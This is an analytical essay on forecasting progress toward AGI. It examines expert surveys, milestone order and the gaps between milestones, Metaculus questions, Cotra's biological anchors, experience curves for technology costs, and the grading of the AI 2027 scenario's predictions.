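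| Chen, about 80% | August 2026 | Not stated | Internal estimate |

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, because they measure progress toward four different endpoints. Brockman's and Chen's estimates are still some evidence that people inside OpenAI thought AGI was close. Those people know things that outsiders don't, but they also have an interest in saying AGI is close. A listener would learn more from a prediction of what OpenAI's next system will be able to do.

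### Early success may not be on the path

All these estimates assume that what AI developers have achieved so far is progress toward AGI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, attacked this assumption in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He argued that researchers would succeed at a limited task, treat it as a first step, and suppose that more steps of the same kind would lead to human intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Although the monkey is closer to the moon, it can't get there by climbing.

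The record of early predictions shows this clearly for chess programs. Second Thoughts made a similar argument about language models in 2023. A model could do well in an advanced high-school biology exam with shallow reasoning and enormous knowledge, although before GPT-4 almost anyone would have said the exam required a good deal of reasoning. Someone who had counted the exam as a large part of the distance to AGI would have had to reduce that share.

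Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a version of this problem in their own results. Developers make up for a model's lack of memory by giving it a huge amount of text at once, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search for documents. Both workarounds are useful, but rereading everything takes more and more computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience, so some of the apparent progress may not lead toward AGI.

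Gary Marcus goes further. He told an audience at the Royal Society that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, and that language models imitate only one of them, R&D World reports. Marcus is also one of the 33 people who signed the paper that gave GPT-5 a score of 57%. The two positions are consistent, because someone can agree that a model has 57 of the 100 points and deny that its developers can get the other 43 by the same method.

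The reply to Dreyfus is that recent progress has been much broader than a chess program's. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores rose in seven of the ten abilities, and OpenAI didn't have to build a separate system for each. A method that produces gains in mathematics, reasoning and hearing is more likely to lead to AGI than one that wins at a single game. Reasoning from a first step to the goal is a fallacy only if someone treats the conclusion as certain, because some first steps do lead to the goal. In 2016 it would have been reasonable to suspect that predicting the next word was a dead end for understanding language, but that suspicion would have led to poor forecasts of the next ten years.

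So the evidence to look for is breadth of improvement, and at present it is mixed. Seven abilities improved, which counts against Dreyfus, but his argument still has force for the three that didn't, especially memory storage. In April 2026, ByteDance and Peking University published a method that lets a language model adjust some of its internal parameters while in use. Thompson, who is not a skeptic, regarded it as an intermediate step and did not change his countdown.

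### The distance can grow

Dreyfus questions whether developers are heading in the right direction. Even if they are, the total distance may grow, as it did from 100 units to 130 in the previous section. Driverless cars are the standard real-world example.

In 2007 several self-driving cars did well in an urban driving competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, and a multi-billion-dollar race to commercialize them followed. Sixteen years later, Second Thoughts reported that cars from Waymo and Cruise had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but the technology still wasn't ready for general use. Engineers had known from the start about rain, potholes and roadworks. They hadn't expected people to disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, or a car to drive into a construction site and stop in wet concrete. They could only discover the rarer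 problems by driving far enough to encounter them, which they couldn't do until they had solved the common ones.

An engineer who said in 2007 that the work was 80% done might have been right about the problems known at the time, but was wrong to assume there were no others.

Later developments in driverless cars support both sides. A working service took much longer than people expected in 2007, and Cruise's owner has closed its robotaxi business, but Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities.

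A forecaster can partly correct for hidden problems. If similar projects have usually turned out about 30% longer than they looked, someone who has covered 60 of 100 visible units should divide 60 by 130 and say 46%. Saying 60% and then lowering it each time the total grows would be the predictable kind of revision discussed earlier. The right allowance for hidden problems is hard to choose because there are no earlier AGI projects to compare with, and it might not be positive. The researchers Hanson questioned about language seem to have overestimated the distance, or at least greatly overestimated how long it would take to cover.

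Hendrycks and colleagues fix the list of abilities in advance, so the total can't grow and a score of 57 can't later turn out to be out of 130. But hidden problems would then appear as things that an AI with a perfect score still couldn't do, and people would start to argue about whether the list had described AGI in the first place. Second Thoughts defends this sort of goalpost-moving, arguing that people often learn that a task doesn't require general intelligence only by seeing a machine without it succeed.

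### There may be no end point

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most radical objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They deny that AI's effects on the world change abruptly at any threshold of ability. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which was a milestone because observers could tell at once that it had happened and it mattered immediately. If we define AGI by what a system can do, reaching it has no particular consequences, since businesses and institutions may take decades to make use of a new ability. If we define it by economic effects, we can only recognize it long afterwards. On this view, the fraction of the way to AGI is no better defined than the fraction of the way to industrialization.

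The events of 2026 support them. Thompson's log records declarations that AGI already exists not only from Brockman and Huang but also from Ali Ghodsi of the software company Databricks and Mark Gubrud, who used the term in a 1997 paper and says he invented it. When Gubrud made his announcement in March, the countdown on the same page stayed at 97%. People have declared AGI's arrival at different times, and nothing unusual happened on any of those dates, so it is fair to doubt that AGI is a definite endpoint.

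The obvious answer is to stipulate an end point. A perfect AGI Score is a definite target whether or not anything dramatic happens when an AI achieves it. Measures without a target, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, can show that one model is ahead of another but can't produce a fraction. Once the end point and the weights are fixed, the claim that AI is "57% of the way" can be true or false.

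But a stipulated end point may not be the one people care about. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score measures human-level mental ability and doesn't directly predict automation. They list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after a perfect score, including AI that could create a pandemic, AI that could carry out all AI research on its own, and AI that could do almost every job more cheaply than people. A government worried about pandemics would learn little from knowing that AI was 57% or 90% of the way to AGI, because the ability it fears might arrive at either point or already exist. It would learn more by asking how far AI is from that ability and whether the ability will arrive before the defenses against it.

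## Are the order of milestones and the gaps between them easier to forecast than dates?

The order of milestones determines whether a dangerous ability arrives before the defenses against it, and the gap determines how long defenders have to prepare. Few people publish forecasts of either, but predicted dates for several milestones imply both. In 2016 AI Impacts collected predicted dates for 32 tasks, which form 496 pairs. Enough time has passed to check the predicted order of many of these pairs.

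### Ten tasks from the 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports researchers' estimates of when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Between 24 and 52 researchers answered for each task. The table lists ten tasks with fairly clear outcomes, in the order researchers expected them. The outcomes up to 2023 come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander graded the whole list.

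| Task | Expected wait from 2016, in years | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds, a video game | 3 | Not by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 5.6 | Not yet |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft 2, a strategy game | 6 | Not yet |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 7.8 | 2022 |
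| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 | 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 8.4 | Not yet |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 10 | 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 33.8 | 2025 |

The Putnam date is based on a November 2025 report by the Chinese company DeepSeek that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. Robots can fold laundry, but none has clearly matched a store employee's speed. The robots that moved Thompson's countdown to 98% in July 2026 sealed a plastic bag in only 40% of attempts, so assembling any LEGO set is probably still some way off.

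These ten tasks form 45 pairs, and in 37 of them it is clear which task came first. Researchers predicted the order correctly in 17 of the 37, slightly worse than chance. They were right about 12 of 14 pairs among the six tasks that AI has achieved, but only five of the 23 pairs in which AI has achieved one task and not the other. They had expected AI to master video games and laundry before it could write an essay or do hard mathematics.

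Ten hand-picked tasks can't give a reliable percentage, but they show where the errors are. Section 4's argument for order claims assumed that both milestones are on the same path. Writing essays and solving mathematics problems turned out to be roughly on one path, since language models improved at both, but folding laundry was on another.

Researchers could get the order of milestones right and still be very wrong about the gap between them. They correctly expected the essay milestone before the Putnam one, but they put the two 24 years apart, and the actual gap was about two years.

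### What counts as achieving a task

Alexander found that the same researchers had done well on dates. By his count, AI reached six of the milestones earlier than their median forecast and six later, which suggests no bias in either direction. Only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% confidence interval. The dates were right on average while the order was poor, the reverse of what we would expect if relative claims were easier to forecast. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average but still distort a ranking.

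Patrick Levermore (2023) reached a kinder verdict on the order. His *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore also scored altered versions of the forecasts:

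| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.19 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| Forecasts shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

Shuffling the forecasts, which destroys their order but keeps the overall pace, worsened the score more than stretching every wait, which changes only the pace. The researchers' order must therefore have contained real information. However, Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once, and another version of his post gives the original score as 0.21. He also scored them in February 2023, when researchers still earned credit for thinking that the Putnam was far off, which they would no longer get.

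Both reviews depend on judgment. Levermore counted ten of the 32 tasks as achieved, but thought the true number could be from seven to 15. Alexander summarized the laundry task as requiring a robot as good as the best humans, while the survey required only one as good as a median store employee.

The word "feasible" causes more trouble, because a lab may be able to do something but choose not to. In 2019 Google DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft 2, above 99.8% of ranked players, and the company then moved on. Perhaps it could have beaten the best players with another year's work. Counting StarCraft as feasible in 2020 on that basis is debatable, but it would move the researchers' record on the ten tasks from worse than chance (17 of 37 pairs correct) to better than chance (23 of 40).

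### The predicted order keeps changing

When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, researchers gave 2027 as the median date for winning at poker, which AI had done in 2019. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which this group expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did. Angry Birds was again the task they expected soonest.

But the 2022 group had corrected one of the largest errors. On Alexander's figures, the 2016 group expected the Putnam milestone 25 years after the LEGO one, while the 2022 group expected both in 2027. The 2022 group's Putnam date was only about two years too late. Between the surveys, the date for proving publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier, while the date for LEGO moved one year later. Not every change in the order was an improvement, since researchers in 2019 were more optimistic about LEGO than those surveyed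 in 2016, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*.

Forecasts for individual tasks continued to move in different directions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 2022 and 2023, 21 of the 32 forecasts moved earlier and the other 11 moved later. If the researchers had changed their minds only about the speed of progress, nearly all the dates should have moved the same way.

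The 2023 survey added seven tasks. Its respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house after 17 years, write a good machine-learning paper after 19, prove theorems publishable in top journals after 22, and solve a famous open problem in mathematics after 27. Three years later, AI systems are proving new theorems, although it is debatable whether they do so routinely at the level of top journals. No robot can wire a house, and that task, which respondents expected first of the four, now looks likely to come last or close to it.

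### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, the roboticist who extrapolated computing power, observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers fairly easily but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that people get the order wrong because they tend to rank tasks for a machine by how hard people find them. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

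His explanation was that evolution improved our ancestors' ability to see, balance and grasp over hundreds of millions of years, so we now do these things without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved much more recently, and it feels difficult because we are bad at it, not because it requires more computation.

The surveys contain several examples of this mistake. In 2016 researchers gave surgery an even chance of being automated by 2053. Those who had studied in Europe, North America and Asia all thought automating AI research would take at least 80 years. In 2023, when researchers named occupations they thought would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computer and mathematical work. By 2026 Brockman was claiming that AI wrote 80% of OpenAI's code.

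But someone who had reversed the intuitive order would have made other mistakes. AI could transcribe speech in a noisy room, a perceptual task that children manage without effort, before it could do well at the Putnam. The supply of training data probably matters as much as how long ago a skill evolved. Developers had vast amounts of text and recorded speech to train on, but very few recordings of robot hands assembling LEGO. Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to rank tasks by how hard people find them, but it doesn't provide a better ranking.

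### A ladder with the order built in

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a way to avoid guessing which tasks are harder. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert gets a fixed time, t, per task.

| Rung | Examples of what the system must do better than experts |
|---|---|
| One-second AGI | Recognize objects, judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
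| One-minute AGI | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts |
| One-hour AGI | Sit exams, diagnose patients, write short articles |
| One-day AGI | Develop a new app, review a scientific paper |
| One-month AGI | Supervise a large project, write an operating system |
| One-year AGI | Nearly everything |

Ngo's scale for a single expert's work stops at one year, because he thinks people can almost always break longer projects into parts that take a year or less. He describes superintelligence by increasing the number of people instead of the time, as a system that outperforms eight billion humans working together for a year.

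The order of the milestones nearly follows from their definitions. A month of work consists largely of shorter tasks, so a system that can't reliably do an hour's work is unlikely to manage a month's. The claim that one-hour AGI will come before one-month AGI is therefore very likely to be true, but it rules out almost nothing.

The ladder also can't predict which of two equally long tasks AI will master first. The 2016 researchers got this kind of comparison wrong, although Ngo avoids their worst errors by leaving out physical work. The ladder doesn't give the time between rungs either. In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were close to one-minute AGI and a couple of years from one-hour AGI, but that estimate didn't follow from the definitions.

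Forecasting the gaps between milestones requires an assumption about how fast task length grows, because their order alone is consistent with a thirty-year wait at any step. Counting working time, there are 5.9 doublings from a minute to an hour, 3 from an hour to a day, 4.4 from a day to a month and 3.6 from a month to a year. If task length doubled at a constant rate, the step from an hour to a day would take about half as long as the step from a minute to an hour.

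Experts' forecasts for task length suggest that they find the gaps between milestones hard to predict. In April 2026 the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown in 2027, but more likely they answered the two questions separately and didn't check what their answers implied about the gap.

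### The gap between two Metaculus questions

Forecasts on Metaculus's two main AGI questions can show whether the gap between two milestones is more stable than their dates. The easier question, on "weakly general AI", requires a system that can do well in a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game. The harder one, on the "first general AI system", requires a system that can give expert-level answers on any subject, succeed in programming interviews and physically assemble a model from a kit. Both also require the system to pass a Turing test.

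The median dates for the two milestones were about 63 months apart in August 2025 and 67 months apart in a later reading. By July 2026, the medians were August 2028 and October 2032, a gap of 50 months. Across the three readings, the gap varied by 17 months, more than either date, which varied by 16 and 11 months.

So the gap was no more stable than the dates. In the last change, forecasters moved the easier milestone later and the harder one earlier, which shrank the gap by more than either date moved.

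Alexander, writing in 2023, had found that the two medians more or less moved together. Both observations fit the standard formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If two dates are equally uncertain, the gap between them is more certain than either date only when their correlation is above 0.5. News about the general pace of AI, such as the release of GPT-3 in 2020, moves both forecast dates in the same direction and leaves the gap fairly steady. News about one milestone, such as a robot that can assemble things, moves only one date, so the gap changes too. When there is little general news, the gap can easily be less stable than either date.

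Three readings are enough to refute the claim that gaps are always steadier than dates. We can't estimate from them how much the gap usually moves, because they contain only two changes, and some of the movement may come from changes in who answered. We also can't judge whether any of the forecasts was accurate, because neither milestone has been reached.

Subtracting one median date from another can also give the wrong median gap. Suppose a forecaster thinks that three futures are equally likely. The two milestones arrive in 2027 and 2040 in the first, in 2030 and 2031 in the second, and in 2035 and 2036 in the third. The median dates are 2030 and 2036, six years apart. But the gap is one year in two of the three futures, so the median gap is one year. To find out what forecasters think about a gap, one has to ask them about it directly.

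### From human-level AI to superintelligence

AI Impacts has asked researchers about the gap between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and machines vastly better than humans at everything. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that the second would arrive within two years of the first. In 2023 the median answer to nearly the same question was again 10% for two years, and it was 60% for thirty years. The median chance that HLMI would dramatically speed up technological progress was also unchanged, at 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Over the same period, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier.

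This is the best evidence that people revise gaps less than dates. But stable gaps can still be wrong, and respondents may have kept these numbers because they had little reason to think about them. Alexander suggests that people often give a wait that merely sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. Someone who does this for two milestones will also give the same gap between them every time. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical date on the task list moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same wait. The surveys' 69-year gap between two almost identical definitions of full automation also shows that a reported gap may reflect little thought.

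The AI Futures Project instead calculates the gap from the automated coder to superintelligence with a model of AI research that has roughly three stages. In the first, AI takes over more and more of the coding. Once it can do all the coding, the limits on research are computing power for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until AI can replace the company's best researchers. In the third, AI that is better at research produces still better AI.

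In that last stage, better taste speeds up research, but each further improvement is harder to find, and computing power can't grow as quickly as the number of AI researchers. If the speedup outweighs these obstacles, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, and superintelligence may follow within months. Otherwise, it may take many years. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander says that nobody knows how research progresses when there is far more talent than computing power, and that even the AI Futures Project has low confidence in its answer.

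The group has lengthened this gap by about two years. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives within about a year of AI that can replace human programmers. In the default results of the group's December 2025 model, the automated coder arrives in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, 38 months later. The date for the coder moved more than the gap did, to about four years later than in the scenario.

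In proportion, however, the gap grew as much as the wait for the coder. Both roughly tripled, with the wait going from about two years after publication to more than five. This would be expected if the main change was a lower estimate of the speed of progress, since slower progress lengthens both. The comparison is rough because the scenario was deliberately fast, while the model's results are medians.

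Short gaps can also look more stable than they are. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's medians for the automated coder and for AGI were about a year apart. In April he moved the coder's date about a year and a half earlier. A one-year gap can't shrink by that much without reversing the order, so comparing the changes in months tends to make the gap look more stable than the date.

Much of the disagreement about AGI dates is about gaps like these. Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected AGI early with those who expected it late. Both groups predicted 2025 about equally well, so they probably differed mainly over how long the remaining progress to AGI would take.

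### Milestones as triggers for action

A government doesn't have to forecast the date of AGI if it can act when it sees an earlier milestone. Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers choose such milestones in advance. Their examples are AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either event should make planners reconsider any policy that assumes AGI is far away.

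Evidence of a danger can trigger the policy that addresses it. Security measures should follow the demonstration of a dangerous ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers can follow signs of displacement in the labor market.

But a trigger works only if the gap that follows it is long enough. If A is the trigger and B is the event that people need to prepare for, the condition is

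T(B) − T(A) > time to notice A + time to respond

This condition depends only on the gap between the two dates. A government can satisfy it without knowing whether A will arrive in 2028 or 2040, which is the most practical advantage of relative claims over dates. It does need a cautious forecast of the gap, because a response that takes as long as the median forecast of the gap will be too late half the time.

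Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he separately forecasts how long it will then take until AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. By his forecast, a retraining program started when AGI arrives has a 75% chance of being ready in time if it takes three years to set up, and a 50% chance if it takes ten. But he isn't much surer of the gap than of the date. His 25% and 50% points are seven years apart for the gap and also for the arrival of AGI (2027 and 2034).

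Sarma and colleagues point out that new unemployment insurance and retraining capacity need years of legislation and administration, so governments have to build them before the labor market shows any damage. Preparing in time for superintelligence is harder still. A two-year safety project that began when the automated coder arrived would finish in time if superintelligence followed 38 months later, but not if it followed after one year. The time it takes to notice the milestone also matters, because a company may reach it internally and withhold the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's key data.

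Choosing an earlier milestone as the trigger leaves more time to prepare but makes false alarms more likely. Someone who had decided in 1957 to prepare for AGI as soon as a computer became world chess champion would have started in 1997, decades too soon, even though they had the order right.

For this reason Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single event changed policy dramatically. They prefer to reassess when milestones are reached. That avoids damaging false alarms, but reassessing takes up some of the same gap.

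## Does it help to measure progress against computing power or a published scenario?

People can act on a milestone instead of a date. Forecasters can also measure progress against something other than time. One option is an input to AI development, such as computing power, in which case they estimate how much computation AGI will take instead of when it will arrive. Another is a published scenario, in which case they estimate how far the world has progressed through the events it describes. Neither kind of claim names a date, but most people who make one later convert it to a date.

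### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on an input is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020. It is about transformative AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes as AI that produces a transition as impressive as the Industrial Revolution. Her method runs roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much.
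3. Forecast how quickly better algorithms will reduce that requirement.
4. Forecast how quickly computation will get cheaper, and how much developers will spend on it.
5. Find the year in which developers can afford the training.

The second step has several possible answers, partly because a network that must plan years ahead needs far more training than one that plans seconds ahead. Cotra also considered different anchors, including all the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history, and took a weighted average.

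The first two steps produce a relative claim, that transformative AI needs a certain amount of computation with 2020 methods. This could be true whether developers reach that amount in 2030 or 2130. The other three steps bring the date back. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait is

years = log(computation required / computation available) / log g

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, puts the distance at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. It reports that Cotra's assumptions implied growth of 3.6 times a year, while growth since 2020 has been about 10.7 times a year. The formula above gives a wait from 2020 of 22 years at the first rate and 12 years at the second.

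Changing the requirement moves the date much less. If Cotra's figure was too low by a factor of ten, the date becomes later by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one at the faster. Her figure would have to be off by a factor of about 370,000 to produce a ten-year error, even at the slower rate. For time horizons, the distance to the threshold seemed more uncertain than the speed of progress. Here the speed caused more of the error, although critics mostly ridiculed the anchors.

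Cotra's forecast centered on the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which brought the median forward to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked the assumptions against data from Epoch AI. When he ran Davidson's model with the measured growth rates, it gave 2030.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. Her largest error was on algorithms, which she expected to become 30% more efficient each year, when the measured figure was about 200%. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image-recognition programs dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the newest needed about 44 times less computation to match the performance of the oldest, a halving roughly every 16 months.

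Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress, equivalent to a halving about every 32 months. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet work directly on reducing the cost of training a transformative model. Later research found that measured progress is faster on harder tasks, and that it varies by a factor of ten with difficulty. Her adjustment was sensible given what she knew, but it went in the wrong direction. She had also warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

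Marius Hobbhahn criticized the report for treating quantities like this as single fixed values instead of distributions, which made the final forecast overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

None of this tests the relative claim, because nobody will know how much computation transformative AI requires until someone builds it, or fails to build it with the predicted amount. According to Astral Codex Ten, the anchors fit AI's progress since 2020 and the distance that still seems to remain, but that is an impression. The corrected date of 2030 isn't a success yet, since it has only matched other people's forecasts. The method also assumes that AI is held back by a lack of computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected that a new approach might make the calculation irrelevant. According to the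 retrospective, no such approach had appeared by early 2026.

### Finding today's position

One advantage of the calendar is that everyone knows today's date. On Cotra's scale, people can disagree about the present as well as the future. Six years of progress at 30% a year makes algorithms about five times as efficient, and six years at 200% makes them more than 700 times as efficient. Two people who agreed on the computation used to train a 2026 model could therefore differ 150-fold in their estimates of its effective compute. The case for relative claims depends on knowing how much progress has already been made, which is uncertain on this scale.

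The same difficulty affects newer models. The AI Futures Project also estimates the effective compute that a milestone requires and then forecasts when a company will have it. To place the automated coder on that scale, the group now relies mostly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. In August 2026 the group published a simple version in which the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

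| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months until the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Threshold of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Current uplift of 4 instead of 2 | 13 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 |

The alternatives all come from the group's discussion. The full model implies a threshold of 32, and Anthropic's surveys of its employees suggest the shorter doubling time and an uplift of 4. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study of programmers, as something like a lower bound. The threshold matters least. That is an improvement on time horizons, where proposed thresholds ranged from a month to 125 years. But the largest differences now come from not knowing how much AI helps programmers today.

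### What other technologies show

Engineers have faced the choice between time and inputs for much longer. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making something falls as a power of the total number ever made, an idea he developed for airplanes. The alternative is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time:

Moore: cost = B × e^(−at)

Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

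Here t is time, x is cumulative production, and a, w and B are constants for each technology. Under Moore's law, progress is inevitable. If Wright's law describes a real cause, people can speed up progress by producing more.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these and several other rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data available by some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

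Wright's law, which predicts progress from cumulative production, did best, but only slightly better than Moore's law, which predicts it from time. That is a disappointing gain, because the test of Wright's law used actual production figures for the years being forecast. A real forecaster would also have to predict how much will be produced by each date, so the forecast would depend on dates again.

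The two laws nearly tied because production usually grew exponentially too. If x grows as e^(gt), then x^(−w) equals e^(−wgt), so cost falls exponentially with time at the rate a = wg. The two laws then make the same forecasts, and nobody can tell which is right. Their forecasts differ only if the growth rate of production changes. Suppose the production of solar panels, which had been doubling about every three years, suddenly grew faster. Wright's law implies that costs would fall faster too, while Moore's law implies that they would keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to decide between the laws.

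The later paper *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law had errors of the same sign and similar size in the vast majority of cases. Most of the errors therefore didn't come from unexpected changes in production, so basing forecasts on units produced instead of years wouldn't have removed them.

### How fast errors grow

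Cost forecasts do have something that AGI forecasts lack, a tested estimate of how wrong they will be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it moves by the average amount plus a random shock, and later years build on the result. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

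(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of K², the variance of the yearly changes. The τ is there because each future year adds another shock. The τ²/m reflects the forecaster's error about the trend itself, which does more harm the further ahead the forecast goes. The fraction at the front allows for having to estimate K from the same data.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice the predicted size because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. They corrected for this with one extra parameter, shared by all the technologies.

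In 2013, for example, a solar panel cost $0.82 per watt. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, K was 0.15, and there were 33 years of data on price changes. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the first formula gives 32/30 × (17 + 17²/33) = 27.5. Multiplying by 0.15² and taking the square root gives a typical error of 0.79 in the logarithm of the price, or a factor of 2.2 in the price itself.

| Years ahead | Forecast price per watt | Typical error, first formula | Typical error, shocks that carry over |
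|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.50 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | $0.30 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.1 |
| 17 | $0.15 | factor of 2.2 | factor of 2.8 |

With the correction, there is about a 5% chance that solar panels will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013, so the direction of change is quite predictable. A factor of 2.8 is about ten years of progress at the usual rate, which makes the date of a particular price much less predictable. Even with about 33 years of data, someone who forecast in 2013 that panels would reach $0.15 in 2030 could easily have been wrong by a decade.

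There are several reasons to expect forecasts of AI capabilities to do worse. The most basic is that AI capability has no constant unit, whereas a watt of solar capacity in 2013 is much the same as a watt in 1980. Farmer and Lafond call finding constant units a ubiquitous problem even for ordinary products such as television sets, which got much better as well as cheaper.

The closest AI equivalent to a cost curve is the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which Hernandez and Brown measured. Cotra went wrong by relying on their measurement, because the rate of decline for one task was a poor guide to the rates for others. AGI is also defined by new abilities, and this kind of curve can show how quickly the computation needed for an existing ability falls, but not when a new ability will appear.

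AI also has a shorter record. With six yearly changes to learn from instead of 33, the first formula gives an expected squared error two and a half times as large for a forecast five years ahead. And the formula assumes that the underlying trend stays the same, but AI might speed up its own development, which solar panels cannot do.

The samples were also somewhat favorable. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster in the past wouldn't have known which to drop.

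### Grading a scenario

A scenario describes many things changing together, so it doesn't need a single unit. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included figures for benchmarks, company revenues and computing power, as well as a story about how people and governments would react. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what happened.

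They gave each figure a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. If the scenario predicts something after eight months and it takes ten, the multiplier is 0.8. They found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, although most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
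|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The results behind the average vary widely. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, while the coding score had risen by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. The result for time horizons depends on which prediction is used, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that was meant to produce the graph.

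The overall figure also depends on how one averages. Averaging within categories first, and then across them, gave 58% to 66%. Taking all 15 predictions together gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* prefers the lower figures because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. The group was less sure what capabilities a given amount of computing power would produce, and wanted to track that. This is a good reason, and not a self-serving one, since the higher figures would have made the scenario look better, but it is still a judgment about which predictions matter.

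### From a multiplier to a date

Dividing the scenario's timing by the multiplier turns the result into a date. At 65%, an event that *AI 2027* puts 24 months ahead would take 24/0.65, or about 37 months. It would take 41 months at 58%, 32 at 75% and 29 at 84%, so the choice of average alone can move the date by a year.

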